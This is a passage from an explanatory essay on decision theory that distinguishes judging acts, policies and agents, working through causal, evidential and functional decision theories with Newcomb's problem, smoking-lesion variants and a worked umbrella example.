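# Acts, policies and agents: the levels at which rational choice is judged

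## What are the three things being judged: an act, a policy or an agent?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well, given what one wants and believes. It usually begins with a chooser who faces a list of options, but the options can be of different kinds. "What is it rational to do?" can mean which act is best on one occasion, which rule is best to follow across many occasions, or which sort of agent is best to be or to build.

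A promise shows how the three differ. Suppose that Maria borrowed 200 dollars from a colleague and promised to repay it today. The colleague has since moved abroad and will probably never ask for the money. One can judge the act by comparing repaying today with keeping the cash. One can judge the policy by comparing a rule of always repaying with another rule, such as repaying only when the lender is likely to ask. One can judge the agent by asking whether Maria does well to be visibly trustworthy, which depends on her record, her manner and how poor she is at lying. The answers usually agree, because other people hear about unpaid debts. They can differ when today's act has small consequences but other people's predictions about Maria have large ones. The colleague lent the money based on a guess about Maria, made before today's act.

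### Acts, policies and agents

An act is one option taken on one occasion. If A is the set of options open to the chooser, an act is a member a of A.

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the chooser might observe. If X is the set of possible observations, a policy is a function π from X to A, and a chooser with policy π who observes x performs the act π(x). (A policy may also assign a probability to each act instead of picking one.) Maria might observe that her lender is likely to ask or unlikely to ask, and in either case she can repay or not, so she has two acts on any given day but four policies. Seeing her repay a lender who is likely to ask rules out two of the four, but leaves open whether she repays always or only when the lender is likely to ask. A policy therefore includes acts for situations that may never arise, and other people can care about what those acts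 are.

An agent is the physical system or program that carries out a policy. A program p implements a policy πₚ, but it also has a running time, draws power, sits on hardware that can fail, and consists of code that others may be able to read. Two programs can implement the same policy and differ in all these respects. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the difficulties this raises and describes agents that have to reason about themselves as physical systems whose parts can change and work against one another.

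An agent's program determines its policy, and the policy together with an observation determines an act. The reverse does not hold, because many policies can produce the same act today and many programs can implement the same policy. "Level" here means which of the three (act, policy or agent) one is comparing with its alternatives.

### Expected utility

To compare options under uncertainty, decision theorists use expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For an act a with possible outcomes o, each worth U(o) to the chooser,

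EU(a) = Σₒ P(o if a) · U(o).

The probabilities of the outcomes have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat the exam result as fixed when studying affects it. If passing adds 100 units of utility, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and the probability of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.5 without, then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, against 50 for not studying.

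The meaning of "P(o if a)" is disputed. In evidential decision theory (EDT), it is the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given the news that one performs a. In causal decision theory (CDT), it is the probability of the outcome if one brings a about, now often written P(o | do(a)). The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the act regardless of what would normally have led to it. The two probabilities are equal for the student. They differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, just as heads on the first toss of a coin of unknown bias is evidence that the next toss will also land heads.

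Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, isolate the difference in a small model. Some hidden state of the world, s, may influence both the act and the outcome, and the act cannot influence s. Then

EDT: P(o | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · P(o | s, a)

CDT: P(o | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) · P(o | s, a).

The formulas differ only in the probability of the hidden state. An evidential chooser revises that probability based on the act being considered, and a causal chooser does not.

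### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque one holding either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The chooser knows all this and cannot now change what the box contains.

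| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal chooser takes both boxes, because that adds 1,000 dollars whatever the forecast was, while an evidential chooser takes only one, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

The story is artificial, but its structure is common, because it requires only that P(s | a) differ from P(s) for some state s that the act does not cause. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of spouses who predict each other's faithfulness, employers who predict whether a worker will be trustworthy, and parents who predict what their children are up to. Maria's lender is another example. If the stakes are high enough, such a predictor need only be somewhat better than chance.

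Evidential reasoning looks worse in a companion case, the toxoplasmosis problem. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. You would enjoy petting a kitten you've been handed, but infected people pet kittens more often than others do, so petting it is evidence that you are infected. An evidential chooser therefore abstains, while a causal chooser pets the kitten because petting it doesn't cause infection. Everitt and colleagues side with the causal chooser here.

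### Wyeth's ladder

Cole Wyeth, who researches mathematical models of ideal agents, has argued that the long dispute between CDT and EDT comes partly from confusing levels. He arranges theories of rationality in levels, with the most simplified at the top.

Action theory is the top level. It treats the decision maker as separate from the rest of the world, which responds only to the decision maker's acts. Wyeth puts CDT here, along with its extension to sequences of choices and, between question marks, a version of EDT that evaluates only the next act. Treating the decision maker as separate has been a useful simplification. Economics and reinforcement learning (the training of software by reward) both rely on it, and mathematicians have been able to prove things about it.

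One rung down, policy theory allows a policy to affect its surroundings other than through the acts themselves, because its details may be public or may leak out. Wyeth's example is Newcomb's predictor, who knows enough about the player's policy to simulate it. Wyeth places EDT on this rung, along with functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent proposal. Agent theory, at the bottom, is about which physical thing would be best to build. The surroundings can respond to anything about the agent, including its code and hardware. Work on embedded agency belongs here, as does Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", the question of which program is best for a particular machine.

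Wyeth originally called the top rung "decision theory". He renamed it "action theory" because people already use "decision theory" for all three rungs, an example of the confusion he was criticizing.

On this picture, it makes little sense to ask whether CDT or EDT is simply "better". CDT would be a theory of acts for a world where nothing can read the chooser. EDT, which in Wyeth's view is sometimes a theory of policies, would assume less and be harder to use. He compares the question to asking whether EDT is better than embedded agency, since the answer depends on what one wants from a theory. If anything could settle the question, agent theory would, as the most fundamental of the three, but he doubts that it would favor EDT. He finds it odd to assume a world where an agent's policy can be read but the program behind it cannot.

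Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher quoted in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, makes a similar diagnosis. He attributes much of the disagreement between academic decision theorists and writers around the web forum LessWrong to different views about which questions decision theory is supposed to answer.

### Two questions, not one

The ladder sorts theories both by what one chooses (an act, a policy or an agent) and by how one supposes the choice is made when working out its consequences. These two things do not go together, although Wyeth's placement of CDT and EDT on different rungs suggests that they do.

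Causal and evidential theorists would still disagree about Newcomb's problem if everyone agreed to judge only acts. The evidential argument for one-boxing treats a single act on a single occasion as evidence about what is in the box, and uses that evidence to compare one-boxing with two-boxing. The causal argument compares the same two acts. Confusion between levels therefore cannot explain their whole dispute, although it may well explain why particular exchanges make no progress.

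*Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, by the LessWrong contributor riceissa (2019), keeps these questions apart. Every theory it compares has the same general form, in which the chooser works out the expected utility of each option under some supposition and picks the option with the highest. One column of its table lists the type of option (acts, policies or whole algorithms), and another lists the type of supposition. For CDT and the plain version of EDT, the options are acts. A further column records whether the chooser takes the latest observation into account before choosing, which matters for policies and is discussed in a later section.

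Another type of supposition is neither causal nor evidential in the usual sense. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that a chooser should treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask what would follow if that function had one output or another. If Newcomb's predictor made the forecast by computing the same function, supposing a different output means supposing a different forecast as well as a different act. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* informally describes the theories as differing over which non-causal correlations should count in evaluating a decision. CDT counts none of them, EDT counts all of them, and FDT counts those that arise from the shared function.

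Each kind of supposition can be applied to acts or to policies, and the choice sometimes matters. Everitt and colleagues extended EDT to an agent that acts repeatedly over a fixed lifetime and found two natural versions, which are equivalent when there is only one decision. An action-evidential agent conditions on its next act and, as they put it, asks about "what I do next". A policy-evidential agent conditions on everything it would do from now on and asks about "the kind of agent I am".

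Action-evidential and policy-evidential agents choose differently in a longer form of the kitten problem. The agent may meet a kitten later, but first it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Neither agent would pet a kitten if it met one. The policy-evidential agent immediately infers from this that it is less likely to be infected, so it decides the doctor is not worth the fee. The action-evidential agent draws no conclusion from how it would treat a kitten it has not met, so it goes to the doctor. Both agents are evidential and have the same model of the world, but they act differently in the first step because one judges acts and the other judges policies.

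Everitt and colleagues proved that the split between judging acts and judging policies disappears for causal decision theory (CDT). In their model, the probability of what happens next is the same whether one intervenes only on the next act or on every act the policy prescribes for the rest of the agent's lifetime. This is because intervening on future acts gives a causal chooser no new evidence about the hidden state, including any forecast that is already part of it.

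This result depends on how the model represents a policy. Everitt and colleagues treat it as a list of acts, each set separately. A model could instead treat the policy as a separate variable that comes causally before the prediction, so that the policy affects the forecast. Barnett takes roughly this approach in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. His "policy-based causal decision theory" keeps causal supposition, rejects ordinary CDT's answer to Newcomb-like problems, and gives the policy its own node in the causal diagram. He then has to explain what such a node represents and at what time a policy exists, and he devotes part of the thesis to this. This seems to be the main difficulty for causal policy choice. Someone standing in front of the boxes can clearly take one or both, but it is less clear that they can now bring about a policy that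 the predictor examined last week.

FDT also comes in both forms. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a choice among acts, but add in a footnote that their preferred formal version uses policies, which makes a difference in some problems with several agents. Updateless decision theory (UDT), an earlier proposal by Wei Dai, switched from acts to policies in version 1.1 for a similar reason. Suppose two copies of a program receive different numbers and do best by giving different answers. Under the original version, both copies answer "A". Under version 1.1, the program chooses a whole mapping from numbers to answers, so one copy answers "A" and the other "B".

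The resulting grid looks like this.

| What one chooses | Causal supposition | Evidential supposition | Supposition through the decision function |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act | Ordinary CDT | Ordinary EDT; the action-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues | FDT as a choice among acts; the first version of UDT |
| A policy | The policy-based CDT of Barnett | The policy-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues | FDT as a choice among policies; UDT 1.1 |
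| An agent | Which program would do best if a designer installed it? | How well should one expect to do, on learning that one is this program? | UDT2, on a tentative reading by riceissa |

The bottom row has few entries, and the first two are questions rather than worked-out theories. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz comes close to this level in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, the chooser supposes that a mathematical function has an output which it may not in fact have, and nobody has a settled account of how to reason from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz asks why the chooser should not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Agents of that kind could exist, so this is an ordinary supposition about what kind of agent one is.

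The columns, like the rows, are not cleanly separated. Demski, commenting on riceissa's post, described the three kinds of supposition as clusters rather than finished formal options, and said he thinks of them as two separate dimensions: causal or evidential, and logical or not. Dai's position supports this, since he prefers to condition evidentially on statements of the form "this source code outputs this act (or policy)", while Yudkowsky and Soares reason from such statements with something closer to a causal diagram. Both approaches belong in the right-hand column, but they differ over much the same thing that divides CDT from EDT.

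Wyeth has since moved some way towards this view. In a follow-up essay he counted EDT "loosely" under action theory, placed the main difficulties of FDT somewhere between acts and policies, and credited Demski with observing that theories of intelligence simplify along axes other than Wyeth's ladder. His technical work also covers more than one rung. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, studies an agent that belongs to the world it is learning about, which was the concern of his lowest rung, and has it choose one act at a time by evidential reasoning. He prefers this to planning a whole policy because an embedded agent cannot assume that it will control its later acts. If radiation flips some bits in a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, for instance, its plan to "just behave properly" in the next room is worth very little.

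## What is the best choice in Newcomb's problem at each level?

### The best act

For an evidential chooser, the best act in Newcomb's problem depends on how accurate the predictor is. Let R be the probability that the forecast is correct, and suppose that R is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. The evidential expected utilities (in dollars) are

EU(one box) = R × 1,000,000

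EU(both boxes) = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever R, the probability that the predictor is right, is greater than 0.5005. If the predictor is right three times out of four, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. The threshold is so low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If it could hold only $10,000, R would have to be above 0.55.

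Nozick expected people to disagree only if the predictor was almost infallible, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if it was right 60 percent of the time (R = 0.6). Even at that reliability, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected value, $600,000 compared with $401,000. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do, and notes that several philosophers now discuss the problem with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time.

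A causal chooser has no use for R. Let p be her probability, before she decides, that the million is in the box. Her act cannot change what is there, so the same p appears in both sums:

EU(one box) = p × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. This is the dominance argument, which Nozick illustrated with a friend who can see inside the opaque box. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, they will want you to take both boxes. The philosopher James Joyce gives a version without boxes. A psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He adds that on Friday he paid a million into your account if he expected you to refuse. Refusing the bill now will not add anything to the account.

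Dominance arguments can fail, though. The student who saw no point in studying used one, and it failed because studying affects the result. Much of the dispute about the act is over whether a dominance argument also fails when the act is merely evidence about the state of the world, as one-boxing is evidence about the forecast. Evidential theorists think it does, while causal theorists think a dominance argument fails only when the act affects that state.

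### The best policy and the best agent

In the standard problem, the chooser observes nothing before choosing, so there are only two policies (leaving aside those that randomize), and each consists of a single act. For an evidential chooser, having a policy of one-boxing is the same evidence about the forecast as being about to one-box. We therefore can't tell from her choice in the standard problem whether she is judging acts or policies.

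The best policy for a causal chooser depends on when she settles on it. Suppose Maria settles on a policy in March, the predictor examines her and fills the box in April, and she makes her choice in May. In March, her policy can still influence what the predictor finds. If it does, the causal value of one-boxing is R × $1,000,000 and that of two-boxing is $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. These are the same as the evidential values, and she should settle on one-boxing. If she first thinks about it in May, neither policy can affect the prediction, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

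Choosing a policy early favors one-boxing only if the forecast responds to that policy. A predictor who went only by Maria's age and home town would make the same forecast whatever policy she chose in March, so Maria would still do better by two-boxing. She also needs some way to make the March policy hold in May, which is the problem of binding oneself.

The best agent to build depends on what the predictor examines. If the predictor reads the agent's program, a designer should install a program that takes one box. If the predictor relies on outward signs, the best agent is one that looks like a one-boxer and then takes both boxes, for $1,001,000. An agent can rarely fool a highly accurate predictor this way, but may often be able to fool a mediocre one.

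A causal theorist can accept all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, although the act of one-boxing is still irrational. On this view, someone who arrives without that disposition and takes both boxes made a mistake earlier but is now choosing rationally.

### Transparent boxes

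If both boxes are transparent, the best act differs from the best policy for evidential choosers as well. The chooser sees whether the large box holds a million dollars before she decides, so taking only that box gives her no further evidence about what it contains. Evidential and causal choosers therefore take both boxes, whatever they see. A good predictor expects this and leaves the large box empty, so they usually get $1,000.

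There are two possible observations and so four policies. To compare them, we have to specify what the predictor forecasts, because the chooser's act can now depend on the forecast. As Neal points out, someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million and only one on seeing an empty box makes every forecast wrong. The opposite policy makes every forecast right. The simplest fix is to assume that the predictor forecasts what the chooser would do on seeing the million, and fills the box if it forecasts that the chooser would take only one. With R = 0.75, the policies are then worth the following before the chooser looks.

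| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | $750,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | $750,250 |
| Take both | Take one box | $250,250 |
| Take both | Take both | $251,000 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind only if the million is there. An evidential chooser would pick this policy before looking, but she would not carry it out if she chose an act after looking. Wyeth put EDT on the policy rung of his ladder, but in this problem ordinary EDT behaves as a theory of acts.

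In this version, Yudkowsky and Soares would take only one box even after seeing the million, while the philosopher Frank Arntzenius has called people who do so "insane". The philosopher Preston Greene sides with the one-boxers in *Rationality and Success* (2013). He argues that a rational agent should follow the plan that was best at the beginning, even when another act looks better now.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

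One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis, who favored two-boxing, took the title of a 1981 paper from it. With R = 0.75, one-boxers leave with three times as much on average as two-boxers, and everyone knew beforehand that they would. If rationality should help people get what they want, it seems odd that the supposedly rational choosers do so much worse.

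Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and later Lewis, gave the now-standard reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Most two-boxers face an empty box, so they can have either nothing or $1,000, and they take the $1,000. Most one-boxers can have either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and they take the smaller amount. The one-boxers are richer because they had better options, and each of them could have had another $1,000.

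The reply that the predictor rewards irrationality is less secure than it looks. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects that the predictor rewards anyone it expects to one-box, whatever reasoning leads them to do so. He reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis charitably, as claiming only that the predictor rewards an act that is in fact irrational. But that claim will not persuade anyone who doubts that one-boxing is irrational. He thinks two-boxers should simply accept that rational agents do worse in this problem.

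The taunt also causes trouble for evidential theorists. They can use it against causal theorists when one box is opaque, but when both boxes are transparent, they end up just as poor as causal theorists do.

### Greene's two experiments

Greene traces the disagreement to a choice every experimenter has to make, the choice of independent variable. An experiment changes this variable and holds fixed whatever the variable does not affect. A pharmacologist changes the drug and sees what happens to the disease. A decision theorist running a thought experiment can change either the act or the decision theory that a person uses.

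Suppose the experimenter changes the act. The act doesn't affect the forecast, so she holds the forecast fixed and finds that taking both boxes always brings in an extra $1,000. Now suppose she changes the decision theory instead. She gives some people a theory that leads to one-boxing and others a theory that leads to two-boxing, and then the predictor examines them. The forecast now responds to the change, so most people in the one-boxing group get $1,000,000 and most in the two-boxing group get $1,000.

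Both experiments measure causes and effects. Someone can therefore agree with causal theorists about what causes what and how to define expected utility, and still favor one-boxing because they think the experiment should vary the decision theory. Greene concludes that the usual framing of Newcomb's problem as a contest between two kinds of expected utility is a distraction for people who think in causal terms.

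Making the boxes transparent does not change either result. Varying the act still favors two-boxing, and varying the theory still favors one-boxing. EDT recommends one-boxing when one box is opaque but two-boxing when both are transparent, and matching both recommendations requires a third kind of study. This study compares the average earnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, controlling only for things that the act gives no evidence about. When one box is opaque, the forecast can vary with the act, and one-boxers earn more. When the chooser has already seen the contents, the study holds them fixed, and two-boxers earn more. Greene notes that this kind of study finds correlations rather than causes, which is unlikely to bother an evidential theorist.

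One might object that rational choice depends on what the chooser believes, whereas an experiment measures what happens. Nozick originally stipulated only that the chooser has great confidence in the predictor, and we can't infer from this who gets rich. Greene answers the objection by imagining a world in which the chooser's beliefs are accurate and running the experiment there. He points out that anyone who says one-boxers end up richer is already doing this.

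His diagnosis is persuasive for disputes among people who think causally, and it closely fits the distinction between levels, but it does not settle which experiment measures rationality. Greene prefers the one that varies the theory, because if people have equal goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be strange if some of them did worse because they were rational. A two-boxer can answer that someone standing in front of the boxes has to choose an act, and that it is too late to choose a theory to influence the forecast. How theories perform across many different problems is a separate question.

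### A predictor that someone could build

Greene's second experiment assumes that changing a person's decision theory would change the predictor's forecast. This is true if the predictor studies how the person thinks, but Neal describes predictors who work differently. Someone with enough money who was willing to act unethically could set up such a predictor today.

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have studied philosophy. To learn how people in each category choose, it persuades a sample of them that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of accuracy R, using fake testimonials if necessary. If it can't forecast that accurately from the data, it tries again with new people and a lower R, until the advertised accuracy is true. It has to make some forecasts at random so that it is equally accurate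 about one-boxers and two-boxers.

In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people are in a category where 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent are in a category where 55 percent do. The predictor can reach an accuracy of 0.77 by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for about 14 percent of the larger one. These figures imply the following average winnings.

| | Larger category | Smaller category | Everyone |
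|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | $770,000 |
| Two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | $231,000 |

Within each category, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers do much better overall, but only because so many of them belong to the category that gets the million.

Someone who knows her category and how the predictor treats it is not facing a Newcomb problem, because her choice gives her no new evidence about the box. But if the categories depend on something like brain volume or gene variants, she may have no idea which one she is in. Her choice is then evidence about her category, and she should think the forecast is correct with probability R. Neal shows that this can remain true even when she knows a lot about herself that the predictor does not. It can fail if she has reason to think she is unusual, for example if she knows her category is rare.

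Some evidence suggests that this kind of prediction is feasible. In an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992, 40 people answered dozens of questions about whether to cooperate with another player. The experimenters then told them that a computer program had used their answers to predict their choice in a Newcomb problem, and 65 percent took one box. The program did not exist, and only about a dollar was at stake. But Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have predicted about 70 percent of the choices correctly. Neal thinks this is probably an overestimate, since they chose the rule using data from the same 40 people.

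Suppose the predictor forecasts Maria's choice from her height and birthplace, using records of other people. If she changed her policy from two-boxing to one-boxing, the forecast would stay the same. A causal comparison therefore favors two-boxing whether she varies the act or the policy, even though one-boxers as a group are richer. Functional decision theory (FDT) is harder to apply, because the predictor does not model Maria's decision function, but some of the people in its records may have used the same function. Neal leaves open what FDT would recommend.

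He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. In that case he favors one-boxing on causal grounds, because the chooser might be the simulation.

### From the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem

Neal starts with a case almost everyone agrees on and changes it step by step, to persuade one-boxers that they should take both boxes when the predictor uses categories.

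The case is the smoking lesion, which resembles the earlier problem of the kitten and the parasite. Smoking is harmless in this story, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Susan enjoys smoking, and nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke. This includes evidential theorists, who usually rely on the tickle defense. Susan can feel her desire to smoke (the "tickle"), and from this she can already infer that she probably has the lesion. Smoking would give her no further evidence of it, so she may as well enjoy it.

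Neal then changes the story so that the tickle defense no longer works. Everyone now wants to smoke and has the same beliefs, but the lesion makes people more likely to use a decision rule, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke. The desire to smoke is therefore no longer a sign of the lesion, and the first sign is the decision itself. An evidential chooser would apparently abstain. Neal thinks she should still smoke, because smoking has no more effect on cancer than before.

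Arif Ahmed and Ellery Eells had already dismissed cases like this. Ahmed argued that a real lesion would also have to promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and those people should make the same choice under CDT as under EDT. Neal avoids this objection by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells argued that rational people all use the same decision rule, so a lesion could not affect which one they use. Neal replies that people who are trying hard to be rational still make mistakes about decision theory, sometimes for decades.

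The next step is what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Suppose that 80 percent of adults in Toronto would make the same choice, but nobody taking part knows which choice it is. The predictor does know, and fills everyone's box if the majority would take one box and nobody's if the majority would take both. If you start out undecided between the two possibilities and regard yourself as typical, then on taking one box you should think it 80 percent likely that most people do the same:

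(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Your act is therefore good evidence about what is in the box, and the evidential values are $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing. Yet either everyone's box in Toronto is full or everyone's is empty, so two-boxers there always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The objection that one-boxers end up richer doesn't apply in this case.

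The argument extends easily to the standard problem, in which the predictor makes different forecasts for people in different categories. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps bowling skill. Any of these differences might explain how a predictor is right 80 percent of the time. You don't know which of them matter, but whatever the explanation is, you would be better off taking both boxes if you knew it. He concludes that you should take both boxes even without knowing it.

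An evidential theorist will resist that inference. Ahmed considered a similar argument, in which the chooser can take a genetic test that reveals what the predictor must have forecast. He replied that she faces a different problem after the test, because her act is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so different acts can be rational before and after. Neal thinks this has an implausible consequence. In the version where the lesion affects the decision rule, an evidential chooser would apparently pay to find out whether she had the lesion and then smoke whatever she learned.

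The argument is therefore strongest against people who would smoke in that version. If they ignore the evidence that their own decision provides about cancer, they need a reason to treat such evidence differently when a predictor is involved. Someone who would abstain has no such inconsistency, and Neal suggests that the debate should focus on this case. The step from Toronto to the standard problem can also be challenged, because one-boxers in the standard problem really are richer on average. An evidential chooser who does not know her category will say that the averages for everyone are the ones that apply to her.

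Some evidential theorists would rather agree with Neal that the chooser should take both boxes. Eells extended the tickle defense to Newcomb's problem, arguing that whatever allows the predictor to succeed must work through the chooser's beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so an evidential chooser takes both boxes. Brian Skyrms tested this idea by modeling a chooser who gradually shifts toward whichever act currently looks better, and found that she can get stuck while still undecided. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Huttegger builds models of deliberation in which she does settle on taking both boxes. In his account, evidential and causal decision theory still conflict only if she expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

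### Can the decision come before the prediction?

Perhaps the strongest argument for one-boxing is one that a causal theorist could accept. Wolfgang Spohn was a committed two-boxer for decades and used to be satisfied with the answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, but he later found that answer "self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theory supports one-boxing once we separate the act of taking a box from the decision to take it.

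The decision is a state of mind that causes the act. Neither the forecast nor the act causes the other, so something else must explain why they match so often. Eells supposed that some unknown factor influences both the forecast and the decision. The decision then has no effect on the forecast, and the chooser should take both boxes. Spohn proposes that the decision itself causes both the forecast and the act. A decision to one-box then helps to bring about the million, so a causal chooser should make that decision and carry it out.

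He illustrates the difference with another story about smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, you may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by some route that does not involve smoking, then you should not have the desire if you can help it, and so you should not smoke.

The difficulty is that people in Newcomb's problem usually start to deliberate when they are already standing in front of the boxes. Spohn answers that they may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and that deliberation only reveals this to them. In the same way, you have probably believed for years that no polar bears live wild in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing with a related idea. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which must include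 a follow-through after the ball is in the air, and argue that such an extended process links the choice to the prediction.

Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. If Maria can still change her mind in May, at least part of her decision comes after the forecast, and the dominance argument applies to that part. If she can't, Spohn has a good case, but he is recommending something closer to a lasting disposition than to an act she selects in front of the boxes.

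Which of them is right also depends on what the predictor observes. Spohn imagines a predictor who observes the chooser's consistent rationality over a long time, and a settled commitment would plausibly influence that forecast. The commitment would not influence a predictor who looked only at birthplace and brain volume.

### What philosophers think

Philosophers remain divided. In the most recent PhilPapers survey, conducted in 2020 and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 39 percent of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31 percent accepted or leaned toward one box, and 31 percent gave other answers (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). The total exceeds 100 percent because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The question did not distinguish acts from policies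 or agents, so some of the one-boxers and two-boxers may not disagree.

Specialists lean much more heavily toward two-boxing. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73 percent of the 48 decision theorists who answered favored two boxes and 21 percent favored one.

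## When does choosing the best act also give the best policy?

In most everyday problems, someone who picks the best act in each situation also follows the best policy. A short proof shows why, and each of its premises points to a way in which picking the best acts can fail to give the best policy.

### The ordinary agreement

Suppose Maria will observe x and then perform one act. Her policy π gives an act π(x) for each x. The proof needs five premises.

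- The probability of each observation, P(x), is the same whatever her policy is.
- What happens after an observation depends on the state of the world and on her act there, but not on what she would have done after a different observation.
- She remembers what she has seen and done.
- She changes her beliefs by conditioning. On observing x, her new probability for any hypothesis is her old probability for it given x.
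- She ranks her options by expected utility, and her utilities do not change.

Let s be the unknown state of the world and u(s, a) the utility of performing a in that state. Before she observes anything, the value of a policy is

V(π) = Σₓ Σₛ P(s, x) · u(s, π(x)).

Since P(s, x) = P(x) · P(s | x), this equals

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) · [Σₛ P(s | x) · u(s, π(x))].

The sum has one term for each observation, and the policy affects the term for x only through the act π(x). Changing the act for one observation leaves the other terms unchanged, so Maria can maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. Within a term, P(x) is a fixed positive number, so it doesn't affect which act is best. The part in brackets is the act's expected utility conditional on x, which is what Maria would maximize if she waited to see x before choosing an act. The acts she would choose that way therefore make up a best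 policy.

The converse holds only for observations with positive probability. An observation with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, so a policy can be best even if it prescribes a terrible act in response to that observation.

Suppose Maria decides each day whether to take an umbrella after seeing the weather forecast. The forecast is for rain on 40 percent of days, and it then rains with probability 0.8. On the other 60 percent the forecast is for dry weather, and it rains with probability 0.1. A day with an umbrella is worth 8 to Maria whatever the weather. A day without one is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. After a forecast of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 8 on average and leaving it is worth 2. After a dry forecast, taking it is worth 8 and leaving it is worth 9. Averaged over all days, the policy of taking the umbrella only after a forecast of rain is worth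 8.6, always taking it is worth 8, never taking it is worth 6.2, and taking it only after a dry forecast is worth 5.6.

| After a forecast of rain | After a dry forecast | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | Take umbrella | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.0 |
| Take umbrella | Leave it | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.6 |
| Leave it | Take umbrella | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6 |
| Leave it | Leave it | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2 |

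The best policy combines the two best acts. Leaving the umbrella at home after a dry forecast adds 0.6 whatever Maria does after a forecast of rain, so she can choose what to do after each forecast without considering the other.

The example also shows what conditioning contributes. Before Maria hears the forecast, her probability of rain is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. If she underreacted to a dry forecast and lowered this only to 0.3 instead of 0.1, she would take the umbrella every day and get 8.0 instead of 8.6. Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, gave a general argument that someone who will choose after learning something does best, by her present beliefs, to plan to condition on what she learns.

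### When the world responds to the policy

Suppose a lender studies Maria before deciding whether to lend her money. The loan is worth $100 to her if she repays it and $300 if she keeps the money, with no later consequences. The lender offers the loan with probability 0.9 if she would repay it and 0.1 if she would not. Before the lender decides, the policy of repaying is worth 0.9 × 100 = $90 to her and the policy of keeping the money is worth 0.1 × 300 = $30. Once she has the loan, keeping the money is worth $300 and repaying it is worth $100.

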